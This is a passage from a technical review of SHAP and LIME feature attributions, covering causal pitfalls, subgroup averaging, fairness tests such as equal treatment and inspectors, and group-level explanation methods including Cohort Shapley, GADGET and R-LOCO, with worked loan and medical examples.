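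Sometimes, though, neither version suits the question. Suppose researchers want to predict people's underlying blood sugar level from two features, a blood test reading and the effect of any sugary drink taken just before the test. The reading is the underlying level plus the effect of the drink. The level and the drink's effect are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

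The best model subtracts the drink's effect from the reading, and its predictions are perfect. Marginal SHAP gives the reading a global score of 1.13 and the drink 0.80. Conditional SHAP gives the drink 0.28. The drink has no connection with the underlying level, but both methods rank it as a useful feature because it helps the model correct the reading.

Statisticians call this collider bias or suppression. Two unrelated causes of a result become related among people with the same result. Here, if two people have the same reading, the one who drank more sugar must have the lower underlying level. Every accurate model trained on these two features would use the drink, so comparing models wouldn't reveal the problem.

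*cc-Shapley* (2026) also uses an example about diabetes risk and proposes Shapley values that take causal knowledge into account. In that example, these values give no importance to the feature that has no real bearing on the disease. The paper argues that observational data alone are unlikely to remove collider bias, because two different causal structures can produce the same data. Researchers therefore need some causal knowledge before they calculate the values.

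#### Predictors and causes

Even a stable ranking from an accurate model may list signs of a disease instead of its causes. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* examines how patients respond to GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It cautions that highly ranked predictors may be markers of disease severity or treatment complexity. If the number of other medicines a patient takes ranked highly, for example, stopping those medicines wouldn't necessarily improve the response to the drug.

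*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* similarly warns that, in fertility treatment, a high importance score for embryo quality isn't evidence that improving it would raise the chance of a live birth. The study's model was well calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, but good calibration doesn't remove confounding.

The distinction is harder to maintain when a ranking leads directly to treatment. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* lists walking speed, hippocampal volume and a protein in the spinal fluid among the features that predict mild cognitive impairment. The paper states that these are predictors, not causal risk factors. But its system also matches features a patient could change, such as walking speed, with existing treatment guidelines.

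Slow walking may be an early symptom of the same decline that affects memory. If so, training patients to walk faster might not protect their memory. There may be good reasons for the training, but they would have to come from the evidence behind the guidelines, because the SHAP ranking provides none.

Advice to researchers can blur the distinction too. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* tells clinical modellers that interpretability can turn statistical predictions into "clinical insights". In its example, sedative use was among the most influential predictors in a model based on 52,554 intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections. Sicker patients may need more sedation, so sedative use could rank highly simply because sicker patients do worse.

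### How often researchers make the step

Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers in business research that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data and not just about the model. Among the 56 papers in leading journals, the figure was 16.1%, which implies about 54% for the other 125. Human reviewers and a language model classified the papers, and the researchers resolved disagreements.

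The papers made claims about which smartphone features customers prefer, which customers are likely to leave and what satisfies hotel guests. One recommended machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard form of regression. Of the 181 papers, 97.8% interpreted the scores as measures of feature importance, and 75.4% also drew conclusions about direction. Neither reading is a mistake if it is limited to the model's predictions.

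Some of the 42.5% may reflect loose wording. A researcher might write that price "drives" satisfaction while knowing that the evidence concerns a model's predictions. But a hotel manager who read the paper would probably change prices whether or not the researcher meant the causal claim.

The figure is for business research and may not apply to medicine. All the medical studies cited above include warnings against causal readings, but a few careful papers can't show how common the mistake is in their field.

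### Using a ranking to form hypotheses

Wang and colleagues instead recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one study they describe, researchers used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with causal forests, a machine-learning method designed for that purpose. In another, researchers used SHAP to relate production settings to quality in a manufacturing system and checked the result in the real process.

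*Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with brain haemorrhage, similarly describes its SHAP results as "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory", although they appear under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis".

This use of SHAP is easier to defend because a hypothesis doesn't have to be true to be worth testing. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) gives the example of a scientist who predicts disease risk from patients' genes and then studies the genes with the highest scores. If one of those genes is irrelevant, the scientist has wasted an experiment. Without a ranking, the scientist would have had to choose among thousands of genes and might have wasted many more. The test needs new data, because a pattern found in one set of records will usually look convincing in those same records.

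Ranking a gene too low is a harder error to correct than ranking one too high, because genes left off the shortlist don't get tested. The gene that causes the disease may be missing only because the model relied on a correlated one instead. Before ordering experiments, the scientist should check which genes are strongly correlated with the leading ones and consider testing them as well.

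## Why subgroup claims go wrong

A global average can hide how a model treats different people, so a bank might instead average SHAP values within groups, such as salaried applicants, applicants under 30 or female applicants. It could then read each set of averages as a description of how the model treats that group. That description is exactly right only in a narrower sense than most people expect.

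### What a group's scores add up to

An applicant's SHAP values add up to the gap between that applicant's output and the average output over the background data. The same is true of averages. For a group $G$,

$$\sum_{j} \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_j(X) \mid X \in G\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X \in G\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big]$$

The features' signed means therefore add up to the gap between the group's average output and the background average. If two groups' scores use the same background, subtracting one group's means from the other's gives each feature's share of the gap between the groups' average outputs. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 paper in which Lundberg applied Shapley values to group gaps in this way.

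If the model is a weighted sum, each term has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_j(X) \mid X \in G\big] = b_j\big(\mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X \in G] - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\big)$$

In a linear model, a feature's signed mean SHAP value for a group is its coefficient times the difference between the group's average value and the background average. Suppose a lender's output is 3 × income + savings. Applicants under 30 match the background average on income, but their average savings score is 0.5 lower. Their signed mean is 0 for income and −0.5 for savings, so savings correctly accounts for the whole gap in average output. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use young applicants' incomes, because income has three times the weight of savings for every applicant.

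In the loan model, the salaried and the self-employed have the same average output, so there is no gap to divide among the features. All three features have a mean signed SHAP value of zero in both groups, even though the model uses different rules for the two groups. Analysts who want to know which features matter within a group usually use mean absolute SHAP values, which don't add up to the gap or to any other useful quantity.

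### Which applicants to compare with

The table gives the mean absolute SHAP values for salaried applicants in the loan model. The model, the applicants and the exact calculation are the same in every row, and only the background data change.

| Background | Income | Savings | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Salaried applicants | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-employed applicants | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

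With all applicants as the background, the scores explain why salaried people's outputs differ from the overall average. Savings gets some credit because half of those applicants are self-employed. With only salaried applicants as the background, the scores explain why salaried people's outputs differ from one another, and income gets all the credit. With only self-employed applicants as the background, the scores explain why a salaried person's output differs from the self-employed average, and employment status ranks first.

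An analyst who asks "What does the model use for salaried applicants?" wants the middle row, which is the only one that matches the rule.

Using a group's own members as the background always gives a SHAP value of zero to the feature that defines the group. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women and the lender deducts 5 points from every woman's score. With all applicants as the background, sex has a SHAP value of −2.5 for each woman and 2.5 for each man. If an auditor compares women only with women and men only with men, sex has a SHAP value of zero for everyone, so the results don't show the penalty.

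Using everyone as the background has the opposite drawback for small groups, because most comparisons are then with people outside the group. Gajewski and colleagues warn that this can mislead analysts who study subgroups, such as patients who respond to a treatment differently from most people. Their simulated hospital has one group of 1,000 patients and two of 5,000. With the full training data as the background, ten in every eleven comparisons for a patient in the smallest group would be with patients from the other two.

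### Effects that cancel within a group

Suppose half of the bank's salaried applicants who work overtime are permanent staff and half are contractors, and working overtime has a SHAP value of 0.3 for permanent staff and −0.3 for contractors. The signed mean for these applicants is zero and the mean absolute value is 0.3. Neither average shows that overtime helps some people and hurts others. To see both effects, the analyst would have to separate the two kinds of worker or plot the individual SHAP values.

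### Probabilities, log-odds and ratios

A model that predicts repayment can output a probability $p$ or its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Logistic regression and many boosted models add up feature effects in log-odds, then convert the total to a probability. SHAP can explain either output, and the choice can change how two groups compare.

Suppose a missed payment lowers everyone's log-odds of repaying by 1. A 95% chance of repaying falls to about 87%, and a 50% chance falls to about 27%. Missed payments therefore have about three times as large an effect on a group of borderline borrowers as on a group of safe ones when measured in probability, even though the effect in log-odds is the same for both groups.

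The scale also determines the size of the gap between groups that the mean signed SHAP values divide among the features. Imagine one group in which everyone has an 80% chance of repaying and another in which half have a 99% chance and half a 61% chance. Both groups average 80%, so there is no gap in probability. But the second group's average log-odds are about 1.1 higher, and SHAP would divide that difference among the features if it were run on the log-odds scale.

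Insurers often think in ratios, such as a premium that is 20% higher for young drivers. Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle (2020), in *X-SHAP*, adapt KernelSHAP to produce scores that multiply instead of adding, so that a score of 1.2 means the feature raises the prediction by 20%. They applied it to car-insurance records and reported scores for drivers under 30, using the geometric mean of the individual scores. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.)

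Scores averaged this way explain the ratio of geometric means, which can differ from the ratio of average premiums. If half of a group pays £400 and half pays £1,600, the average is £1,000 but the geometric mean is £800. If everyone in the background pays £1,000, the multiplicative scores would show the group as 20% cheaper, although its average premium is the same. Ratios are a sensible choice for insurance, but an analyst who uses them should not describe the result as a gap in average premiums.

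### From the group to its members

An ecological fallacy is a mistaken conclusion about individuals drawn from a figure about their group. Okeson and colleagues warn that averaged attributions can lead to this mistake. They also point out that an overall average can hide harmful behaviour towards one group, such as older patients.

Averaging within a group helps only if the group's boundary matches a boundary in the model's rules. Suppose half of the loan model's applicants under 30 are salaried, as in the population. Their mean absolute SHAP is then 0.40 for both income and savings. "Income and savings matter equally to young applicants" sounds like a finding about young people, but splitting by age has just reproduced the global chart. (The next section covers methods that search for the right boundaries.)

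Even in a well-chosen group, the average explanation can differ greatly from those of individual members. Among salaried applicants, with everyone as the background, income's average score is three times that of savings. But for about a fifth of these applicants, including A, savings has the larger SHAP value.

### Small groups

Many unfair effects may fall on people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women from one ethnic minority. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. A test set of 1,000 applicants would average 25 people per combination, with fewer in the rarer ones.

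With so few people, chance alone can produce large differences. Among salaried applicants in the loan model, the absolute scores for income have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. The average over 20 such applicants therefore has a standard error of 0.10. The averages of two random samples of 20 would differ by more than 0.2 about one time in six, even though the model treats both samples the same way. With 2,000 people in each sample, the standard error would be only 0.01.

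Rare features make this worse. In the earlier bankruptcy example, one bankrupt applicant in a group of 20 would raise bankruptcy's mean absolute score from 0.1 to 0.59, enough to move it above the phone contract. Using a small group as its own background adds another error. Every explanation then shares the same imprecise reference, so averaging them doesn't remove the error.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the same difficulty for ordinary fairness measures, which compare outcomes such as approval rates. With a fixed threshold, auditors often raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a test that adapts to group size. It uses a standard large-sample test when a group has enough people and Bayesian inference when it doesn't, and it identifies groups too small for the data to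 reveal any disparity. The method is for outcomes, but averages of attributions need the same caution, because a group of eight people is often too small to support a conclusion either way.

### Groups chosen after seeing the scores

If an analyst tests 40 groups for a difference in a feature's average score and no real differences exist, about two will still pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Reporting only those two would make them look like discoveries. The standard protection is to choose the groups using half of the data and test them on the other half.

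That protection doesn't work if the analyst uses the scores themselves to define the group. Suppose an analyst picks out the 1% of salaried applicants whose savings have the largest SHAP values, ignoring sign. The model doesn't use savings for any of these applicants, but their mean absolute SHAP is about 0.72 for savings and 0.60 for income. The analyst could therefore mistake them for a hidden group whose savings matter more to the model than their income. The savings scores are large because these applicants have very high or very low savings, which SHAP credits as it does Applicant A's.

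This false discovery would also appear in new data, because other salaried people with extreme savings would get large scores too. No significance test would reject it, since the pattern is a real feature of how SHAP calculates scores. Changing these applicants' savings and running the model again would expose the error.

### Explanations that fit some groups better

Comparing two groups' attributions also assumes that the explanations are equally good for both. With exact SHAP, this assumption can fail just because one group is larger. If nine in ten of the loan model's applicants are salaried and the background includes everyone, the mean absolute scores are as follows.

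| Group | Income | Savings | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried (90% of applicants) | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Self-employed (10%) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The model's rules for the salaried majority and the self-employed minority are equally simple, but the feature that the model ignores gets 0.04 for the majority and 0.36 for the minority. These scores could easily mislead an analyst into thinking that the model weighs many factors for the self-employed and only income for the salaried.

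#### Two early studies

In 2022, two teams independently measured differences in explanation quality between groups on real data. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They defined fidelity as how closely the explanation's predictions match the model's.

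LIME's average fidelity exceeded its fidelity for the worst-served group by 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points. The largest gap was for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, with students grouped by race. For logistic regressions the gap was never more than 2 points, probably because LIME's weighted sum approximates them better. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, and training the model on equal numbers from each group did not eliminate the gaps.

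SHAP showed no difference between groups when it used every feature, but it had to, because its scores then add up exactly to the model's output for each person. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some of the features, as people often do to make explanations readable, SHAP showed differences too.

They also proved that such errors can distort a fairness audit. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 60% of women, but the explanations' own predictions would approve 63% of men and 58% of women. An auditor who relied on the explanations would see a 5-point gap that doesn't exist. The false gap always equals the difference between the groups' average errors. (Equal average errors don't guarantee good explanations, though, since errors in opposite directions cancel.)

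In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used a different test of fidelity, among other measures. They added a little noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five and recorded how much the prediction moved. If it moved a lot, the explanation had missed something important. The fact that SHAP values add up exactly doesn't help SHAP on this test.

Dai and colleagues ran 162 comparisons between groups, covering three datasets, two types of model and six explanation methods. The groups differed significantly in 18.5% of all the comparisons, 29.6% of those for SHAP and 11.1% of those for LIME. Balagopalan and colleagues measured whether the explanation reproduced the prediction, but Dai and colleagues mostly measured other things, so the apparent conflict between the two teams' results for SHAP and LIME may not be real.

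Thirty of the 162 results were significant at the 5% level, well above the eight or so expected by chance. But 11 of the 30 concerned the number of features with sizeable scores, and Dai and colleagues accept that these differences may correctly reflect a model that uses more features for one group. The noise test also depends on how close predictions are to 50%. In a logistic model, a small change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% about five times as much as one near 95%, so a group with more borderline cases could appear to get worse explanations even if the explanations were equally good.

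These experiments used small models and standard benchmarks, so they show that differences can occur but not how common they are in current systems. They also don't establish that minorities usually get the worst explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), attributes that finding to a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues. But Dai and colleagues describe the same paper as presenting a way to use SHAP to explain a model's unfairness, which is a different subject.

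### Comparing attributions to test for fairness

A common fairness standard, demographic parity, requires a model's outputs to have the same distribution in each protected group, such as men and women. Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter standard, equal treatment, which requires the SHAP values to have the same distribution in each group. Since each output is the sum of its SHAP values plus a constant, a model that meets this standard also has demographic parity.

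Average SHAP values can differ between two groups even when the distribution of outputs doesn't. Suppose a lender's model outputs income + savings. One group averages 2 for income and −2 for savings, and the other averages −2 and 2. The outputs can have exactly the same distribution in both groups, so comparing them shows no difference. But with a background drawn equally from both groups, the average SHAP values for income and savings are 2 and −2 in the first group and −2 and 2 in the second.

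#### The inspector

To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second model, the inspector, to predict people's protected group from their SHAP values. They use a third of the data to train the original model, a third to train the inspector and a third to test it. They measure the inspector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random member of one group a higher score for belonging to that group than it gives a random member of the other. If the SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, the AUC is 0.5, apart from random variation.

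In a simulation, one input feature was correlated with the protected characteristic. When the outcome depended on that feature, the inspector detected a difference between groups. When it didn't, the inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5, while inspectors that used the raw inputs falsely detected one. Attributions have an advantage here because they reflect a difference between groups only if the model uses it.

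Mougan and colleagues also tested a model that predicts income from US census data, comparing racial groups. The inspector could tell the groups apart better from SHAP values than from predictions. Education contributed a lot to the difference, and weekly working hours contributed less. (The higher AUC doesn't mean there was more unfairness. One can calculate the predictions from the SHAP values, so the SHAP values always carry at least as much information. And if education is correlated with other features, retraining could shift its share to them.)

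A protected characteristic can have a SHAP value of zero even when the model's outputs differ between groups. Mougan and colleagues prove that checking this value is enough to detect such differences when the model is a weighted sum of independent features, but they give a counterexample for dependent features. Suppose a model's output is a single score, which is −1 or 1 for people in the first group and −2 or 2 for people in the second, with equal probability. Group membership gets a SHAP value of zero for everyone, under both marginal and conditional SHAP. Yet a lender that approved anyone with an output above 1.5 would approve half of the second group and none of the first.

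#### Differences that aren't different treatment

An inspector can beat chance even when the model treats the groups alike. In the income-plus-savings example, the lender applies the same formula to everyone, so a man and a woman with identical files always get identical outputs. The inspector would still flag the lender, because the groups have different finances. The claim by Ferrara, who worked with Mougan on the method, that beating chance proves the model treats the groups differently is therefore too strong.

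There may still be a good reason to object to the lender. For instance, it may weigh income and savings in proportions that have nothing to do with repayment. An auditor would need repayment records to check that, because the SHAP values can't show it.

#### Differences the test misses

The inspector can also miss real differences. Suppose employment status is the protected characteristic in the loan model. The model has demographic parity because its outputs have the same distribution in both groups, but the SHAP values for income and savings are distributed differently. Guessing "salaried" whenever income's SHAP value is larger in magnitude than that of savings would be right for about 80% of applicants. But Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression for their inspectors, and a logistic regression on these two SHAP values would do no better than chance, because the values for each feature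 average zero in both groups and differ only in spread. An AUC of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove equal treatment.

The background matters here too. When Mougan and colleagues work through an example like the income-plus-savings one, they subtract each group's own average from its scores. This leaves every average at zero, so a logistic regression would fail to detect a difference that a shared background would make obvious.

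Better inspection of the explanations can't solve the most serious problem. Suppose a lender's model outputs an applicant's income score if the applicant is a man, and the negative of that score if the applicant is a woman. Half the applicants are women, and income scores are symmetric around zero with the same distribution in both groups. SHAP then divides each output equally between income and sex.

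| Applicant | Output | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, income 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man, income −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Woman, income 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Woman, income −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lender rewards men for earning more and penalises women for it. But the outputs have the same distribution in both groups, and so do the SHAP values. The lender passes both demographic parity and equal treatment, because neither standard depends on which people get which scores.

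#### Comparing similar people

To detect this lender, an auditor has to compare men and women with the same income. Popoola and Sheppard build their definition of a fair explanation on this idea:

$$P\big(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\, A = a\big) = P\big(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\, A = b\big)$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation, $A$ is the protected characteristic, and $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains the features relevant to the decision, excluding proxies for $A$. People who match on the relevant features should get explanations with the same distribution, whichever group they belong to. The lender above fails this condition at every income except zero.

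Deciding which features are relevant is the difficult part, and the auditor can't settle it by calculation. If a model uses postcode as a proxy for race, an auditor who counts postcode as relevant will compare only people with the same postcode, and the effect will disappear from the comparison.

Popoola and Sheppard describe several newer tests as partial versions of this definition.

| Test | What it compares | What it controls for |
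|---|---|---|
| $\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$ | Explanations of similar people in different groups | Similarity between the people |
| EDiff | A person's explanation before and after changing only the protected characteristic | All other features |
| GESD | How much each group's explanations change when the inputs change slightly | The size of the input changes |
| MESD | The same, for combinations such as race and sex | The true outcome and small group sizes |

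EDiff would detect the lender that reverses its rule for women. But from this description, it would pass any model that doesn't take the protected characteristic as an input, because changing an unused entry changes nothing. Such a model could still discriminate through postcode. Popoola and Sheppard raise a related concern, that changing only a person's sex ignores everything else in the file that sex may have influenced, such as career history. $\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$ doesn't alter anyone's record, but people matched as similar may still differ in ways the matching didn't capture.

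GESD and MESD compare the stability of explanations, not their content. MESD handles small groups by pulling their noisy estimates towards more typical values and giving extra weight to the worst-off groups. But less stable explanations for one group aren't necessarily a fault, since more of its members may be close to the model's thresholds.

#### Whether an explanation can certify fairness

Popoola and Sheppard argue that a method that explains a model only by running it cannot certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Their proof sketch describes a model that behaves fairly on the inputs the explainer tries and unfairly on real applicants, so the explainer would produce the same explanations for it as for a fair model.

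The argument as sketched works only if the explainer's inputs are separate from real applicants' records. SHAP also runs the model on the applicant's actual record, so a dishonest lender couldn't fake every output SHAP uses. But the lender could still manipulate the outputs for mixed records, so clean SHAP values don't guarantee that a lender has nothing to hide. The argument is much less relevant to an honest lender who wants to find a fault.

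An auditor can test for direct discrimination without attributions by changing "man" to "woman" in a real applicant's file and running the model again. The output would change from 1 to −1 for a man with an income of 1, and from −1 to 1 for a man with an income of −1. These changes average to zero over all the men, so the auditor has to look at them individually or by income level to see that the lender has reversed the rule for women.

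## Methods that explain groups directly

Editing real applicants' files shows how a model treats a group if the auditor already knows which group to examine. An auditor who didn't know that the loan model has separate rules for salaried and self-employed applicants would first have to find that split, then describe how the model treats each group. Several methods do one or both of these things without averaging LIME or SHAP scores over a group chosen in advance.

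### Clustering records by their SHAP values

One approach uses SHAP values to define the groups. The analyst treats each record's list of SHAP values as a point in space, runs a clustering algorithm to group nearby points, and describes each cluster by its average SHAP values. This assumes that records with similar SHAP values got their outputs for similar reasons.

In *Clusters in Explanation Space* (2019), Schulz, Verma and colleagues tested whether such clusters could reveal subtypes of a disease. They took datasets with known classes, merged the classes into two larger ones, and trained a random forest to tell those two apart. In the cancer data, 8,500 patients had tumours of six immune types, and the forest was trained only to separate three of the types from the other three. They then clustered the records twice, once by the raw data and once by the forest's SHAP values, and measured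 how well the clusters matched the original classes. On their scale, 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Hidden classes | Clusters from raw data | Clusters from SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 artificial classes | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Clothing images | 10 types of clothing | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Brain scans | 4 age bands | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Cancer gene activity | 6 immune types | 0.10 | 0.68 |

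The large improvement on the cancer data probably arose because the data contain 60,498 gene measurements, and SHAP gives little weight to those that don't help the classifier. But the test favoured SHAP, because the forest probably had to learn something about each immune type to separate one set of types from another. A classifier that separates ill people from healthy ones may need to learn only what all the ill people have in common, and its SHAP values would then reveal little about subtypes. On the brain scans, even the SHAP clusters matched the age bands poorly.

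*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) used simulated data in which one class had two built-in subgroups, and the SHAP values of three classifiers all showed both. Such agreement is a useful check, because a split that appears with only one classifier may be a quirk of that model. The analyst still has to choose how fine the clusters should be. In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025), the main clusters matched the simulation's four true classes, but a finer setting divided one cluster into two whose average SHAP values were nearly the same except on one minor feature. With real data, the analyst has no true classes to check such a split against.

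Faults in the scores also affect the clusters. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP values can be stable only where the model is stable, and describes people of nearly the same age whose SHAP values have opposite signs. A clustering algorithm could easily put these people in different groups.

On the loan model, K-means, the usual algorithm, would miss the split between employment groups. Both groups have SHAP values centred on zero, so K-means with two clusters would separate high outputs from low ones and put half of each group in each cluster. Applicant A's SHAP values are 0.375 for income, 0.5 for savings and −0.375 for employment status. A self-employed applicant with an income score of 1.5 and a savings score of 0.67 has almost the same values (0.375, 0.5 and −0.21), although the model applies a different rule. The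 SHAP values do contain enough information to tell the groups apart, since a salaried applicant's employment value is always a third of the income value minus the savings value. But the two groups lie on planes that cross, and clustering algorithms are designed to find separate clumps.

In Amoukou and Brunel's comparison on real diabetes data, averaging SHAP values within clusters identified important features no better than using each person's own SHAP values.

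### Cohort Shapley

SHAP mixes one person's feature values with another's, which can produce people who couldn't exist. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, propose a version called Cohort Shapley that uses only real records. To explain Applicant A, the analyst first decides how close another applicant must be on each feature to count as similar. For every set of features $S$, the method then finds the applicants who are similar to A on all of them and averages their outputs:

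$$v(S) = \bar{y}_{A,S} - \bar{y}$$

Here $\bar{y}_{A,S}$ is the average output of that cohort and $\bar{y}$ is the average for everyone. The Shapley formula divides the total among the features as before.

Mase and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that predicts house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They first explained the prediction for one area with large building lots by comparing it with a single average record. That method ranked crime as the most important feature, largely because it ran the model on an area with large lots and an average crime rate, a combination far from anything in the data. Cohort Shapley ranked crime among the least important features. However, it also assigned high importance to lot size, which the model hardly uses, because areas with large lots also differ in features that the model does use.

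This second property can help an auditor. In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) studied COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Without access to the program, they could use its predictions to estimate how much race mattered for each defendant, even if race wasn't one of its inputs. They caution in the earlier paper that a large score for a protected characteristic calls for further investigation but doesn't prove discrimination.

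#### Thin cohorts

The more features a cohort has to match, the fewer people it contains. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants and counts scores within 0.25 of each other as similar. About 28 applicants have savings similar to A's, because a score of 2 is unusual. Only about five of those also have a similar income. The cohort's average output, including A's own, is about 1.0 if two of the five are self-employed and about 1.5 if four are. The true figure is 1.25, so chance alone could change A's scores noticeably. With ten features instead of three, many cohorts would contain only A.

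Widening the definition of "similar" puts more people in each cohort but makes them less like A. The analyst chooses how wide to make it, and the scores depend on that choice. Mase and colleagues accept that an average over very few people may be poorly determined, but argue that it is still more reliable than the model's output for an impossible person. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) adds confidence intervals for the scores of individuals and groups. These come from the Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the records new random weights and recalculates the scores.

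#### From individuals to named groups

An auditor can add up Cohort Shapley values over any group of people. Over the whole dataset the signed values cancel to zero, so Mase and colleagues also define a squared version, in which $v(S)$ is the squared gap between the cohort's average and the overall average. The values from this version add up to the variance of the outputs (if no two records match on every feature), so they show how much of the variation each feature accounts for.

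Cohort Shapley wouldn't find the split in the loan model, because the analyst has to name the groups. It also wouldn't describe those groups correctly. The features are independent, so with unlimited data and narrow cohorts the method gives A's savings the same 0.5 as SHAP. For salaried applicants as a group, the squared version assigns 0.625 of the variance to income, 0.25 to employment status and 0.125 to savings. The method avoids impossible records by using real people, but it still compares applicants with people who are under the other rule.

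### Splitting the data where effects differ

Regional effect methods start from curves instead of scores. For one record, the analyst varies one feature across its range, keeps the others fixed and plots the model's output. Averaging the curves for all records gives a partial dependence plot, one of the most common global explanations. If the individual curves have different shapes, the average may not describe any of the records. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) call this aggregation bias in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*.

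Their method, GADGET, looks for groups of records with similar curves. It first centres the curves and measures heterogeneity, the typical distance between a record's curve and the average curve. It then tries splitting the records on each feature, for example into working days and days off, and keeps the split that reduces heterogeneity most. It repeats this within each part, as a decision tree does. This produces groups with plain definitions and one curve per feature in each group. Earlier methods clustered the curves and looked for a description of the clusters afterwards, which Herbinger and colleagues warn can lead to misleading interpretations.

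#### Bike rentals by hour

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package for this kind of analysis. Its main example is a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals in 2011 and 2012 from the time and the weather. Hour of day is the most important feature. Its average curve moves the prediction by about 122 rentals, but its heterogeneity is almost as large, at 96, so the effect in individual cases can differ greatly from the average.

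Effector first splits the data into working days and days off. On working days the model predicts one peak for each commute, and on days off it predicts a single peak for leisure rides. Effector then splits the days off by temperature and the working days by year, because the service grew between 2011 and 2012. Together these splits reduce the heterogeneity from 96 to 55, but individual curves still typically differ from their group's average by 55 rentals.

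Gkolemis and colleagues also report how much of the variance in the network's outputs the curves reproduce. One curve per feature reproduces 70.3%. Splitting the curve for hour adds 18.7 percentage points, and splitting the curve for temperature brings the total to 90.2%. The package rejected a split of the curve for working day. That split would have added 5.5 points on its own, but it added nothing after the split for hour because both describe the same interaction. Rejecting it avoids reporting the same interaction twice.

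(The 90.2% measures agreement with the network, not with actual rentals.)

#### The loan model's two lines

In the loan model, the income curve is a line with a slope of 1 for every salaried applicant and a flat line for every self-employed one. Splitting on employment status reduces the heterogeneity of these curves from 0.5 to zero, and it also removes the heterogeneity for savings. GADGET can use one tree for several features at once, and here it would split on employment status first because no other split removes all the heterogeneity. One average curve per feature reproduces only half of the variance in the model's outputs, while separate curves for the two employment groups reproduce all of it.

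This is the description that the averaged SHAP values did not give, and it also defines each group. The slopes depend on the choice of curve, though. GADGET also works with SHAP values, and if the background data includes everyone, the lines for income would have slopes of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0. The split would still be correct, but the chart would show income affecting self-employed applicants' outputs.

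GADGET assumes that simple thresholds can separate the groups. If the lender's rule depended on whether income was higher than savings, a tree would need many splits to approximate the diagonal boundary. Changing one feature at a time can also create inputs unlike the data, such as a freezing afternoon in July. GADGET can instead use accumulated local effects, which change a feature only slightly in records that already have similar values, then add up the resulting changes in the prediction.

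### Grouping records by what the model loses

Amoukou and Brunel's own proposal, R-LOCO, measures importance by prediction error. It builds on an older global method, leave out covariates (LOCO), which compares a model that uses all the features with one trained without feature $j$. With squared error, the importance of feature $j$ for one record is

$$\Delta_j(x, y) = \frac{\big(y - f_{-j}(x)\big)^2 - \big(y - f(x)\big)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

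where $f_{-j}$ is the model without the feature and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $y$, which can be either the real outcome or the output of the model under study. LOCO averages this over everyone. R-LOCO first calculates $\Delta_j$ for every feature and record, then clusters the records by these lists of numbers, and finally averages within each cluster. A new person gets the averages of the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values.

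Amoukou and Brunel tested this on three artificial models in which they knew which features were active for each record. The first has the same structure as the loan model, with one feature that switches between two weighted sums. The second switches between sums of curves, and the third has two switches and multiplies features. The table shows the share of active features, excluding the switches, that each method ranked at the top.

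| Method | Weighted sums | Curves | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the raw inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

Cluster quality clearly mattered, particularly for the third model. The number of clusters mattered less. With K-means on the first model, the result stayed between 96% and 98% for 2 to 20 clusters.

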